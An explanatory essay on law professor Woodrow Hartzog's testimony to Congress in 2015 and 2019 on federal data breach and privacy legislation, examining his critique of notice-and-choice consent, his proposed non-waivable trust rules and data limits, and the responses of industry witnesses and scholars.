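# Woodrow Hartzog's testimony to Congress on federal privacy law, 2015–2019

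## When did Hartzog testify, and what was Congress deciding?

Woodrow Hartzog is an American law professor who studies privacy and the design of technology. He testified before committees of the US Congress three times between 2014 and 2019, each time as the only academic on the panel. The first hearing concerned the powers of an existing agency. The other two concerned proposals for new federal laws. On 27 January 2015, a House subcommittee considered what a data breach law should contain, and on 27 February 2019, the Senate Commerce Committee considered the same question for a general consumer privacy law. The United States had no federal law of either kind. Congress had to decide what companies should owe the people whose data they hold, and whether a federal law should override existing state laws.

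In 2015 Hartzog was an associate professor at Samford University's Cumberland School of Law. By 2019 he was a professor of law and computer science at Northeastern University. He has law degrees and a doctorate in mass communication, and had earlier worked as a trademark attorney and clerked for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. In statements both titled *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, he told the House subcommittee (Hartzog, 2015) and the Senate (Hartzog, 2019) that he spoke in a personal, academic capacity and not as an advocate for any organisation.

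Hartzog drew on his research in his testimony. He and Daniel Solove of George Washington University had read all of the more than 170 privacy and data security complaints filed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal enforcer of consumer privacy. They published the results in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). He then wrote about consent in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), with Neil Richards of Washington University in St. Louis, and about how a product's design steers its users in his book *Privacy's Blueprint* (2018).

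### American privacy law at the time

Many countries regulate personal data through one general statute, but the United States has separate statutes for different sectors. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act covers certain health information, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers financial firms, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers websites that collect data from children. No federal statute specifically governed how a shop or social network outside those sectors handled its customers' data.

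The FTC covered part of the gap with a much older and vaguer law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Hartzog (2014), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, explained how the agency turned this into privacy law. In the late 1990s, online companies began to publish privacy policies voluntarily. When a company broke a promise in its policy, the FTC treated that as deception. Later the agency also treated misleading omissions and misleading website design as deception, and it began to use its power over unfair practices. By statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs.

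This left the agency with broad authority but weak enforcement powers. It cannot fine companies for most first violations of Section 5. It generally has to obtain an order first, and can seek a penalty only if the company then breaks it. It can write general rules under Section 5 only through a procedure that Hartzog called so burdensome that it was largely ineffective, and Section 5 does not cover most non-profits. The FTC also brought few cases. Hartzog counted 55 data security complaints filed by the agency by mid-2014, compared with more than 4,300 breaches made public since 2005. He saw the low number as a sign of restraint, since the agency pursued only what it considered egregious, but a critic could as easily conclude that most careless companies had little reason to fear FTC action.

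Much of the other regulation came from the states. California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and by January 2015 there were 47 such state laws. The three states without one were Alabama, New Mexico and South Dakota, according to CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications firms. Fewer states also required companies to secure data. Republican staff counted twelve in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on "What are the Elements of Sound Data Breach Legislation"* (2015), their briefing memo for that month's hearing.

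Three ideas recur throughout Hartzog's testimony to Congress. The first, notice and choice, is the approach under which a company may use personal data if it discloses its practices and the user agrees or does not opt out. In *Data security professor says it's time to improve internet privacy laws*, a Northeastern University interview published before the Senate hearing, Hartzog explained that the company tells you what it does, and you are considered to have consented because you were free not to use the service. Privacy policies and "I agree" buttons are common examples. The approach closely fits the FTC's early method, because a company that accurately describes an intrusive practice breaks no promise by carrying it out.

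The Fair Information Practices are broader. They are a set of principles, developed over some fifty years, on which lawmakers around the world have modelled most data protection statutes. Hartzog's list for the Senate had eight entries:

- transparency about business practices
- rights of access and correction
- limits on collection and use
- accountability
- minimisation and deletion of data
- accuracy
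- a specified purpose for processing
- confidentiality and security

Notice and choice draws on only some of the Fair Information Practices, mainly transparency. A statute could follow the practices and still limit what a company does after the user clicks "I agree".

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject, and Congress can choose how far it goes. Congress can set a floor, a minimum level of protection that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. If a federal statute gave companies 30 days to report a breach and a state gave them five, companies would still have to meet the five-day deadline for that state's residents under a floor, but not under a ceiling. Congress can also preempt narrowly, for example by setting a single national deadline while letting states decide which kinds of data the duty covers.

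### July 2014: the powers of the FTC

Hartzog first appeared before the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform on 24 July 2014, at a hearing titled "The Federal Trade Commission and Its Section 5 Authority: Prosecutor, Judge, and Jury". Smith (2014), writing for Samford University, traced the hearing to a whistleblower. The witness list in the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Trade Commission and Its Section 5 Authority* (2014) includes Hartzog; Michael Daugherty, chief executive of LabMD, a medical laboratory that was fighting an FTC data security case; David Roesler of the Open Door Clinic of Greater Elgin; and Gerard Stegmaier, a partner at the law firm Goodwin Procter.

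Hartzog defended the agency, saying that it had acted conservatively and consistently and that Congress should expand its power. He warned the committee that a weaker FTC would probably lead to more restrictive and conflicting state laws, which he presented as a cost to business. Six months later, before a different committee, he defended the variety of state laws as a strength. His emphasis had changed, though a person can hold both views, since a strong federal agency and active states may work side by side.

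Committee records show no testimony by Hartzog between the 2019 hearing and 12 September 2023, when he testified about artificial intelligence legislation to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee (Hartzog, 2023, *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*). By that count, he had testified three times before the AI hearing. EPIC's *Woodrow Hartzog*, an undated profile from his years at Northeastern, gives the number as two, which would be consistent if EPIC wrote it before February 2019. The profile at his present university, Boston University School of Law's *Woodrow Hartzog*, says only "multiple times".

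### January 2015: a law on data breaches

The hearing of 27 January 2015, titled "What Are the Elements of Sound Data Breach Legislation?", was almost entirely about data breach legislation and did not concern a comprehensive privacy law. Fred Upton of Michigan, the Republican chairman of the full Energy and Commerce Committee, told members that the wider privacy problems of the online economy would need to be addressed separately. Michael Burgess of Texas, who chaired the subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade, also wanted to keep health care and finance out of the bill because those sectors had their own rules. The exchanges appear in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's printed record, *What Are the Elements of Sound Data Breach Legislation?* (2016).

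Data breaches were in the news. Hackers had taken customer data from Target and Home Depot, and the attack on Sony Pictures in late 2014 had made employees' performance reviews and medical letters public. On 12 January 2015, President Obama released draft language for a single national standard on breach notification, and he asked Congress for legislation in his State of the Union address the week before the hearing.

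The House had already passed a data breach bill by voice vote in December 2009, according to another briefing memo, House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "What are the Elements of Sound Data Breach Legislation?"* (2015). The bill would have required companies to secure personal data and to report breaches unless they found no reasonable risk of identity theft, fraud or other unlawful conduct. The Senate never acted on it, and a narrower bill in 2011 got no further than the subcommittee.

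Hartzog was one of four witnesses, and the other three came from industry. Elizabeth Hyman spoke for the Computing Technology Industry Association, which represented over 2,200 technology companies. Brian Dodge spoke for the Retail Industry Leaders Association, the trade group for large retailers. Jennifer Barrett-Glasgow was the global privacy officer of Acxiom, which sells marketing data and which she said would count as a data broker under any definition.

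All three industry witnesses asked for one federal standard to replace the state laws. They also wanted a harm trigger, a rule that a company must report a breach only if harm to people is shown or likely, and they opposed any private right of action, which would let individuals sue a company for breaking the law. Each had a practical reason for wanting a single standard. After a breach, a company must work out where its customers live, which state laws apply, and whom to tell and by when, while still trying to repair its systems. Hyman said that small firms often had to pay outside lawyers or rely on insurers to manage this.

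Hartzog recommended that a federal breach law displace as little as possible of the existing state and sector-specific laws, and that it require companies to keep data reasonably secure as well as report its loss. As part of the second recommendation, he asked Congress to let the FTC write data security rules, apply them to non-profits and fine companies that failed to comply.

Burgess already favoured a single, flexible security requirement, and the senior Democrats broadly agreed, so Hartzog's recommendation of a security duty met little resistance in principle. The main dispute was over preemption. Burgess remarked that three of the four panellists agreed on it; Hartzog was the exception. The committee's members split more closely along party lines. Upton called a single federal standard the key to passing a bill, provided that it was strong and consumer-friendly, while Frank Pallone of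 New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, refused to support a weak federal standard that replaced strong state ones.

Hartzog supported parts of the President's draft in his written answers after the hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2015). He approved of its coverage of non-profit organisations, its 30-day limit for notice and its requirement that a company give notice unless it could show that there was no reasonable risk of harm. He objected that the draft overrode too much state and federal protection and left out paper records.

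### February 2019: a general privacy law

Four years later, on 27 February 2019, the Senate Commerce Committee took up the larger subject that the House subcommittee had set aside. The hearing, "Policy Principles for a Federal Data Privacy Framework in the United States", was the committee's first on a federal privacy framework in the new Congress.

In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the personal information of 87 million Facebook users without authorisation and used it for profiling. Unlike the card numbers stolen in the 2014 breaches, this data had reached the firm through an app on Facebook's own platform, so a law about reporting thefts would hardly have applied.

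The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It applies across the economy, gives people rights over their data and requires companies to have consent or another legal ground for processing it. In the same year California passed the California Consumer Privacy Act, due to take effect in 2020. It gave Californians the right to learn what data a business holds about them, to have it deleted and to opt out of its sale. Many American companies now had a reason to want a federal law, because they faced strict rules in Europe and might soon face a different law in each of the fifty states.

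Six witnesses appeared, and five spoke for industry groups. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Policy Principles for a Federal Data Privacy Framework in the United States* (2025), a record that the government printed only six years later, lists them:

- Jon Leibowitz, a former chairman of the FTC, for the 21st Century Privacy Coalition, a group of telecommunications companies
- Michael Beckerman for the Internet Association, which represented large online platforms
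- Brian Dodge, again for the Retail Industry Leaders Association, by then as its chief operating officer
- Victoria Espinel for BSA | The Software Alliance, which represents makers of business software
- Randall Rothenberg for the Interactive Advertising Bureau, the trade body of online advertising
- Woodrow Hartzog of Northeastern University, for himself

The committee's leaders had set out their disagreement in their opening remarks. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the Republican chairman, wanted a law that would give consumers more "transparency, choice, and control" and preempt state law, though he insisted that a national framework need not be weaker. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat, said that notice and consent were no longer enough and that Congress could not pass a weaker federal law at the states' expense.

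Hartzog first recommended that lawmakers resist notice and choice, which in his view shifts the risks of online life onto users under an illusion of protection. He then recommended that they instead impose substantive duties that users cannot waive, so that people can trust the companies they deal with, and set firm limits on what those companies may do with data. He still wanted any federal law to be a floor, which had been the first of his two main points in 2015, but in 2019 he raised it in the middle of a discussion of the Fair Information Practices.

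## Why did he tell Congress that consent cannot protect privacy?

Hartzog thought many companies behaved badly, but his case against notice and choice did not depend on that. He argued that even an honest company with a well-written notice would be asking its users for something they cannot give. In his prepared statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, he wrote that consent works best in "remarkably limited doses" and that lawmakers were asking far too much of it.

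Hartzog began with design, arguing that users can click only on what a company offers. He compared this to letting his children choose between the park and the movies, which makes them feel empowered while he avoids the pet store and a conversation about a puppy. Companies can also design those options to get the answer they want. His examples included colourful buttons that draw the eye away from dull grey ones, prompts that make people feel bad about declining, and settings that take real work to use.

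Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska had noticed something similar in the pop-up consent boxes that followed the GDPR, many of which threaten to deny service to anyone who declines. She asked Hartzog whether promises of complete control lead people to share more. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, he said he thought so, because control sounds empowering and makes people feel safe to go ahead, but that it means nothing if they cannot exercise it. When Fischer asked what else the law should value, he named trust, dignity and obscurity, roughly the protection people get from being hard to find or notice.

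Hartzog gave the senators no figures for these claims. His written statement cited Harry Brignull's website on "dark patterns", so they had plausible examples of manipulative interfaces but no measure of how many people such designs trick. The design argument also proves less than he wanted. Even a fair form limits the answers a person can give, and if the problem is trickery, Congress could ban the tricks, as he also wanted, and keep consent. His other objections matter more because better design would not resolve them.

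### Fifteen services and seventy-five permissions

Hartzog next objected that people have too many privacy settings to manage. One setting may be useful, but a person has to manage settings for every service, and he listed fifteen services and devices as examples: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Google, Amazon, Netflix, Snapchat, Siri, Cortana, Fitbit, Candy Crush, a smart TV, a robot vacuum cleaner, an internet-connected car and a Hello Barbie doll. He added that mobile apps can ask for over two hundred permissions and that the average app asks for about five.

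Hartzog did not do this calculation, but fifteen services at five permissions each would make 75 permissions for one person. This is only an illustration, because the fifteen include a car and a doll, which are not phone apps, and nobody counted the permissions each one requests.

The study he cited supports the average. Pew Research Center (2015) examined apps in Google's Play Store and found that they required an average of five permissions before a user could install them. The "over two hundred" is a total across apps, though it could be misread as the number a single app required. *Google App Permissions Basics*, a section of the same study, counted 235 different permissions across 1,041,336 apps. The most that any single app required was 127, and nearly 100,000 apps required none.

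Many of the permissions also had little to do with privacy. Pew Research Center found that 165 of the 235 gave access to hardware functions, such as the phone's vibration, and 70 gave access to some kind of personal information. So 75 permissions would involve far fewer than 75 privacy decisions. And because users had to accept an app's permissions before installing it, fifteen apps would present fifteen decisions, each to accept all the permissions or do without the app. This is less of a burden than the sum suggests, but it gives the user less control over each permission.

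Pew Research Center also reported that 60% of app users had decided against downloading an app after discovering how much personal information it required. This is awkward for Hartzog, because notice evidently does change some decisions. The figure does not show how often, since someone who turned down one app and accepted fifty others would count towards the 60%.

Hartzog also doubted that privacy-protective default settings would solve the problem, because a company can keep asking people to change them. He likened an app's repeated requests to turn notifications back on to a child asking for candy until the parent gives in. Congress could limit how often each company may repeat a request, but people would still have to deal with a great many companies. Brian Schatz of Hawaii expected that number to grow. He told the hearing that once toasters and keys connect to the internet, a law built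 on transparency and control would leave people with hundreds of small decisions a day.

In *The Consent Burden*, Corren asks regulators to account for the burden that consent places on individuals, as they routinely do for the burden that a rule places on firms.

### Notices, and who should read them

Hartzog argued that shorter notices, the obvious remedy, create their own problem. A simplified privacy policy leaves out detail and hides the risk behind general words, while a complete one leaves the reader unsure where to begin. He thought this would remain true even if every technology company merged into one and people had a single policy to read.

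Another witness, Victoria Espinel, who spoke for the business software makers, said people expect a map to use their location for directions but would not expect a flashlight app to track them. The words "we use your location" would be accurate in both apps' notices, so they would not help people tell the expected use from the unexpected one.

Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota cited a December 2018 *New York Times* report that Facebook had given companies including Netflix, Spotify, Microsoft and Amazon access to more user data than people knew, including private messages, without their explicit consent. She asked whether companies were being fully transparent about such sharing. Hartzog said no. He explained that a company can either summarize its practices in digestible abstractions or disclose them in full, and that neither informs people. He called transparency critical but said regulators might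 be a better audience for it than users. Michael Beckerman of the Internet Association gave Klobuchar the more familiar answer that companies should make their terms short and plain.

Hartzog's suggestion fits the FTC's deception cases over broken privacy promises. Jon Leibowitz, the agency's former chairman, counted dozens of them. Those cases did not require customers to have read the promise, so an unread policy can still be useful to an enforcer. Susser (2019) likewise defends the value of privacy disclosures in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, even if consent frameworks have no value. But a company that discloses a harmful practice to the regulator may still continue it unless another rule forbids it.

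### Risks that users cannot judge

Hartzog next argued that even a person who reads and understands the notice has to guess what may happen to her data years later, in combination with data she has never seen, and that the company will always know more about this than she does. He cited a 2015 review in *Science* by Alessandro Acquisti, Laura Brandimarte and George Loewenstein, which found that people's privacy preferences are uncertain, depend on context and are easy to shift. He concluded that millions of separate clicks are a poor guide to what the law should be. The finding is also a problem for his side, because lawmakers who want to choose on people's behalf must first work out what people want.

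Some choices also affect people who had no part in them. If members of Hartzog's family send their DNA to a testing company, the DNA he shares with them exposes information about him, whether or not he consents. I think this and the guesswork about future uses are the hardest objections to answer with a better consent form.

 

In *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, Bougiakiotis (2026) goes further than Hartzog. He rejects the assumption that sharing data mainly concerns the person who shares it, and doubts that even ideal decision-makers would reach the best level of protection.

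Beckerman described a related problem with another kind of control, the right to request data. California's new law let people ask for the data a company held about their "household", and he warned in his written answers that such a request could reveal information about a European guest who had used the wifi.

Hartzog asked lawmakers why they would allow data processing based on fictional consent if it is dangerous enough to need formal permission and people can give meaningful permission only under rare and demanding conditions. He suspected that notice and choice was an indirect way of pressing companies to give up risky practices. If so, he thought Congress should address those practices directly.

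### What the Fair Information Practices miss

Hartzog was less critical of the Fair Information Practices than of notice and choice, and called them necessary. "Privacy" is a vague word, and the principles give companies, advocates and lawmakers in different countries something more concrete to judge a new technology against.

Hartzog did not think the fair information practices sufficient, because they were designed for organisations that gather records into databases. Larger volumes of data and automated decisions now strain principles such as minimisation, transparency and access. The principles mostly do not cover other problems he listed, including the harm that users do to one another on social media, manipulation, the power of large platforms, robots that people treat as human, brain scans that make thoughts harder to hide, and discrimination based on predictions about things that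 have not happened. He added that a framework centred on the individual overlooks harm to groups, and that communities of colour bear a disproportionate share of privacy abuses.

Some items on this list are more convincing than others. Hartzog's own summary of the principles includes limits on collection and use, so they could already cover a rule against using genetic predictions to set insurance prices. Harassment of one user by another is a better example of a gap, since the harasser may hold no database. Hartzog also said the demand for personal data was partly to blame for fake news, addictive design and lives spent staring at phones, so a privacy statute could at most be part of the remedy.

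### The industry witnesses

Leibowitz gave the clearest defence of individual choice at the hearing. Drawing on a report that the FTC published in 2012, while he was chairman, he proposed three levels of consent:

| Kind of data or use | What the company would need |
|---|---|
| Sensitive data, such as health, finances or precise location | The user's opt-in |
| Other personal data | A chance for the user to opt out |
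| Operational uses, such as filling orders or preventing fraud | No request; the law would infer consent |

Leibowitz argued that people differ in how much privacy they want, and that a customer who understands a rewards programme should be free to join it. When Senator Jerry Moran later asked in writing whether the model of notice, choice and consent still made sense, Leibowitz said yes.

His scheme partly answers the objection about quantity, because companies would ask for consent only when the data was sensitive. But it relies on a stable distinction between sensitive and ordinary data, and Randall Rothenberg of the Interactive Advertising Bureau unintentionally showed that seemingly harmless data can become sensitive when someone draws a medical conclusion from it. Asked for an example of unreasonable data use, he imagined looking up egg recipes and having the searches reach an insurer,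 which then raised his premium because of what they implied about his cholesterol.

Rothenberg was closer to Hartzog on consent. He wanted privacy law to do for the internet what car safety law had done for the roads, and told the senators that opt-ins and opt-outs "are not the seatbelts and airbags of the information superhighway". In his written statement he called consent banners notably ineffective at curbing irresponsible practices, but gave no data on them. He asked Congress to prohibit some uses of data outright and permit others. He also praised his industry's YourAdChoices programme, which offers consumers transparency and control.

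Beckerman also acknowledged flaws in the notice and consent model. He proposed that Congress list uses of data that need no consent, so that requests for consent would be rare enough for people to pay attention to them. Hartzog could agree with that reasoning and still dislike the result. Requests become rarer if companies give up risky uses of data, but also if companies use data in more ways without asking, which would benefit an advertising business.

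### Opt-in consent for teenagers

Edward Markey of Massachusetts had written the federal law on children's online privacy, which covers children up to the age of 12. He wanted to protect those aged 13 to 15 as well, and asked Hartzog whether companies should need opt-in consent for them. "Yes, I believe so," Hartzog replied. Moments earlier he had said that notice and choice is particularly hard on children because they lack the practice and knowledge to make decisions. The two answers look inconsistent, since opt-in consent requires such a decision.

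In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, Richards and Hartzog argue that consent is most valid when people face the choice infrequently, can easily imagine the harm that might follow, and have reason to choose seriously. The further a request falls from these conditions, the more suspect the consent. They expect consent to keep a prominent place in the law generally and say they do not want to reject it wholesale, but they object that the law treats a click on a take-it-or-leave-it policy as if two equal parties had struck a bargain.

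By these conditions, a 14-year-old's opt-in to a social network is weak consent. She probably gets many such requests, the harm is hard to picture, and her friends are already on the network. But an opt-in rule also limits the company regardless of how well she chooses. If she ignores the request, the company may not use her data, whereas under an opt-out rule her silence would count as permission. Hartzog's answer to Markey fits his wider view if he meant the opt-in as a limit on companies, which would still have other duties after she clicks yes, but it fits badly if he meant that her consent alone would be enough. The exchange was too short for him to say which he meant.

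Butler, the executive director of EPIC, proposed such a combination in *Protecting the Virtual You*, his 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee. He said that notice and choice had failed, and asked Congress to limit the collection and use of sensitive data to what is strictly necessary for the service a person requests. The law would also require opt-in consent for some uses, such as transfers, and ban the sale of sensitive data.

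Hartzog also supported Markey's "eraser button", a right for people to delete what they posted as children, although in his written statement he had listed delete buttons among the controls that overwhelm people. The eraser button may differ because not using a right to delete doesn't give a company permission to do anything.

### Could better consent answer him?

Specialists have moved toward Hartzog's view. Lemley writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy scholars are abandoning notice and consent "in droves" because of evidence that it does very little to protect privacy. Some still think the law can make better use of consent. Guggenberger sees several ways for regulators to do so in *Consent as Friction* (2024).

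Frischmann and Rajtmajer's *Defending Consent in Privacy Law* (2026) defends consent more directly. The paper accepts that present consent mechanisms are an illusion, but blames the law for requiring only notice and a click. It proposes "demonstrably informed consent", under which an agreement could take effect only after the company produced reliable evidence that the person understood the important terms. Companies already test comprehension in online ethics training, and the paper reports preliminary experiments suggesting that the same methods are feasible for consent.

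This would address much of what Hartzog said about notices. The company would be responsible for making its terms understood, and vague or very long terms would become a liability for it. It might also ask for consent less often, since each request would take effort and perhaps drive customers away.

Comprehension checks would not resolve the objection about quantity and could make it worse. If each check took, say, two minutes, the checks for Hartzog's fifteen services would take half an hour, and people would have to repeat them whenever the terms changed. Frischmann and Rajtmajer identify five specific contexts where they find the case for their standard strong, and using it narrowly would come close to the limited doses of consent that Hartzog accepts. Even there, proof that one person understood a genetic test would not mean that her relatives had consented.

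## What duties and limits did he want companies to bear?

Hartzog wanted Congress to give companies duties that users could not waive. He had argued that clicking "I agree" means little, so he did not think a click should cancel a company's obligations. If Congress required companies to keep personal data confidential but let users waive the requirement, every company could add a waiver to its terms of use, and most people would accept it without reading it. Hartzog therefore asked the senators to forbid such waivers, and wrote that companies should be trustworthy "regardless of what we 'agree' to online".

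Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2023), in *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*, compared non-waivable duties to food safety law, under which shoppers cannot consent to unsafe food. They also distinguished choice, such as joining a service or changing a setting, from consent, which changes what the company legally owes the person. Under non-waivable duties, a shopper could still join a shop's rewards programme, but joining would not release the shop from its obligations. But someone who fully understands a risky bargain, and wants it anyway, may be unable to make it.

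### Four trust rules

Hartzog called these duties trust rules. He took them from his research with Richards, in which they argued that a trustworthy holder of data has four qualities. His Senate statement described what each would require:

- Honesty: the company tells people what matters most to their well-being, even if this puts them off the product, and it is responsible for making itself understood.
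- Discretion: the company presumes that personal data is confidential, does not disclose it against people's interests or expectations, and takes serious steps to remove identifying details.
- Protection: the company does everything within reason to keep the data safe from hackers and other outsiders.
- Loyalty: the company puts the interests of the people who trusted it ahead of its own short-term gain. It may not exploit their limited resources or the limits of their thinking, or engage in unreasonable self-dealing.

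The duty of loyalty adds the most to existing law. A mobile game could describe its data practices accurately, share nothing and store everything securely, yet use what it knows about a player to keep him spending when he wants to stop. Only the duty of loyalty clearly covers that. Hartzog objected only to "unreasonable" self-dealing, which left companies room to profit, but his statement did not explain where reasonable self-dealing ends.

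### Senator Schatz and the Data Care Act

Brian Schatz asked Hartzog to "flesh out" the duty of loyalty. Schatz said a patient trusts her doctor, who has an obligation not to harm her, and does not decide whether the oncologist or the nurse's assistant may see her records. He thought anyone holding personal data should have a similar obligation.

Hartzog gave examples that appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's record. A company assessing a product's risks would have to consider a person's entire well-being and could not put its own interests first. The law could also ban abusive conduct that exploits people's limitations, such as using confusing language, triple negatives or screens designed to trick them into agreeing. Honesty would require a company to volunteer information that people want to know, even if the company would rather keep it from them.

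The ban on abusive conduct would be easier to enforce than a requirement to assess risk, because an investigator can see the triple negative on a screen, while a risk assessment happens inside the company. Hartzog's statement warned against reducing privacy to a "rote checklist", and an assessment that no outsider reviews could easily become one.

Schatz, Klobuchar and thirteen other Democratic senators had already proposed the Data Care Act in December 2018. The Office of Senator Klobuchar's *Klobuchar, Schatz, Senators Introduce Legislation to Protect Personal Data Online* (2018) describes the bill's three duties. The duty of care would require companies to protect identifying data with reasonable security and promptly report breaches of sensitive information. The duty of loyalty would forbid them to use identifying data in ways that harm users, and the duty of confidentiality would extend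 both obligations to third parties who received the data.

These duties roughly match Hartzog's protection, loyalty and discretion, but the bill tied loyalty to harm. Hartzog and Richards objected to that in *We're So Close to Getting Data Loyalty Right*, a 2022 article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They gave the example of a lawyer who makes money from a client's business secrets, which is disloyal even if the client loses nothing. They thought a harm requirement belonged in a duty of care, which is breached by injuring someone or risking injury, but that a breach of loyalty was wrong in itself.

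### Limits on data and design

Hartzog told the Senate that trust rules would not be enough. Some practices might be too dangerous to allow, and others might harm society without betraying anyone's trust. The relatives of a DNA testing customer, for example, may never have dealt with the testing company, so a duty owed to its customers would not obviously protect them. He therefore also wanted data boundaries, outright limits that apply whether or not a relationship of trust exists. He suggested that Congress could:

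- prohibit the collection or aggregation of some kinds of data, such as biometric and genomic data
- require companies to delete data
- take purpose limits seriously, and require companies to have a "legitimate interest" in processing data
- consider a moratorium or ban on technologies that gravely endanger civil liberties

Hartzog gave Senator Fischer an example of unreasonable use, in which a company collects biometric data to verify people's identities and then uses it for surveillance. A purpose limit would allow the identity check and forbid the surveillance. A ban on collection would be safer, because the database would never exist, but people would lose the convenience of the check. He did not say which technologies he would ban or how soon companies should delete data.

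Hartzog also asked for boundaries on how companies design their products, though he said little in his testimony about what these would contain. He is more specific in his book *Privacy's Blueprint*, where he argues that the law should discourage three kinds of design: deceptive design, which misleads people about a product; abusive design, which exploits predictable weaknesses in how they think; and dangerous design, which exposes them to harm.

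Some of this reappears as draft law in the 2023 essay by Richards and colleagues. Their model statute would ban unfair, deceptive or abusive design. The first two terms come from the FTC Act, and the third follows a ban on abusive practices in consumer finance. The statute would also forbid manipulative designs that stop people from exercising their data rights. For instance, a company that had to offer deletion could not hide the button behind misleading menus.

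### A flashlight app that tracks location

Victoria Espinel's example of a flashlight app shows how these approaches differ. Suppose the app is free, records where its users go, and sells the records to advertisers.

Under notice and choice, the developer meets the requirement if its privacy policy accurately discloses the tracking and the sales and the user taps "I agree". The FTC could bring a deception case if the policy were false or misleading, but the developer could respond by rewriting the policy and continuing both practices.

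Under a duty of loyalty, the regulator would compare what each side gets. The developer gets a record of the user's movements that it can sell, while she gets a light that works without her location and takes on the risk that a stalker or thief obtains the record. That looks like self-dealing at her expense, and her tap on "I agree" would not excuse it. The developer could reply that the advertising money keeps the app free, which is a real benefit to her. A regulator or court would then have to decide whether the benefit justified the risk.

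A strict purpose limit would avoid most of that argument. The app does not need location data to provide light, so the developer could not collect it. This rule is more predictable than a loyalty test, but it depends on how Congress defines the purpose. If advertising counted as one of the app's purposes, or as a "legitimate interest", the tracking might be allowed again.

### Reasonable data security

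In 2015 Hartzog had concentrated on protection, telling the House subcommittee that if the law only required companies to report breaches, security would remain voluntary. A company would spend on security to avoid the embarrassment and expense of notifying people, but some companies have little to fear from embarrassment, particularly if they hold data about other firms' customers. This incentive may be weak for a business like Acxiom, the data broker whose privacy officer sat on the same panel.

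He wanted the law to require "reasonable" security, judged by context and industry practice, because detailed rules would be too strict for some companies and too lax for others. The standard has some definite content. Hartzog described a consensus that companies act unreasonably when they fail to:

- identify the data they hold and the risks to it
- minimise what they collect and store
- put administrative, technical and physical safeguards in place
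- prepare a plan for responding to a breach

Representative Tony Cárdenas asked how breach legislation could account for the size of a business. In his written answers, *Additional Questions for the Record* (2015), Hartzog said that a small business with little personal data would not need the same security as Target or Microsoft. He quoted the FTC's criteria, which include the sensitivity and volume of the data, the size and complexity of the business, and the cost of the available tools.

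By 2019 he was wary of focusing too much on security. He told Senator Rosen that a company's "appetite for data creates security problems" and that Congress might limit collection or require deletion. He later cautioned Senator Baldwin that an obsession with security harms could distract from broader privacy protection. A company can misuse data even if it stores that data securely.

### Fines, injunctions and private lawsuits

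Hartzog warned the Senate that without resources and a strong political mandate for enforcement, any data protection framework would be "a pretext for exploitation". He was open to either a new privacy agency or a stronger existing one, but he wanted the regulator to have the power to write rules where necessary, impose substantial civil penalties and seek injunctions quickly. Injunctions can stop harmful practices that a company might otherwise continue, treating fines as a cost of doing business.

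Schatz asked the panel about giving the FTC power to write rules, power to fine companies for a first violation, and more staff. Hartzog supported all three, answering "Yes, across the board." The industry witnesses also supported more resources and mostly supported first-violation fines, but they were more cautious about rules. Leibowitz wanted "guardrails", Espinel supported "targeted" rulemaking, and Beckerman wanted more direction from Congress. This difference matters because a broad duty of loyalty would leave an agency many details to settle.

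The FTC had a small staff for judging the loyalty of every company that holds personal data. Leibowitz wrote after the hearing that it had only 40 full-time employees dedicated to internet privacy and data security. He had suggested increasing the agency's staff by 10% a year for perhaps five years. At that rate, the 40 would grow to only about 64.

Private lawsuits could add to that capacity, and Hartzog's position on them changed. In 2015 Burgess asked whether people should be able to sue a company that was itself the victim of hackers. Hartzog supported such suits only where "demonstrable harm resulted from unreasonable data security practices", and added that not every breach should create liability. In 2019 he wrote that individuals "should have private causes of action", and set no such conditions.

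The different questions may explain part of the change. Burgess had asked about thefts by outsiders, while the Senate was considering everything a company might do with data. The distinction that Hartzog and Richards drew in 2022 would also reconcile the two answers. Under that distinction, careless security violates a duty of care, so the victim should show harm, but disloyalty is wrong even without harm. But Hartzog did not make this distinction for the senators, and his 2019 wording covers security cases too.

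Even an unconditional right to sue might not help everyone whose trust a company had betrayed. Richards and colleagues note that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for privacy plaintiffs to establish standing, the stake in a dispute that a federal court requires before it will hear a case. The Court looks for a concrete injury, so plaintiffs may still have to show harm even if the statute doesn't require it.

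### Loyalty to users and duties to shareholders

Jack Balkin of Yale had developed a similar idea, that online companies should be "information fiduciaries" that owe their users duties like those doctors owe patients and lawyers owe clients. Hartzog cited Balkin in his Senate statement. The best-known critics of the idea are Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen of Columbia.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that the information fiduciary model could deal with companies' market power or with businesses built on pervasive surveillance. They feared it would make lawmakers complacent and lead them to give up on stronger regulation. The LPE Project's reply, *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, quotes their claim that the model could work only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders, undermining basic principles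 of fiduciary law, or both.

The shareholder objection is that directors must serve the company and its shareholders, so they cannot also be loyal to users when the two groups' interests conflict. If a social network earns more when people stay longer and reveal more, its shareholders benefit from conduct that may be bad for its users. A statute could largely resolve this conflict legally, since directors have to pursue profit within the law, and a duty to users would limit them as pollution rules do. If a company can make money only through disloyal data practices, Hartzog and Richards write, "we should celebrate the failure of this business model".

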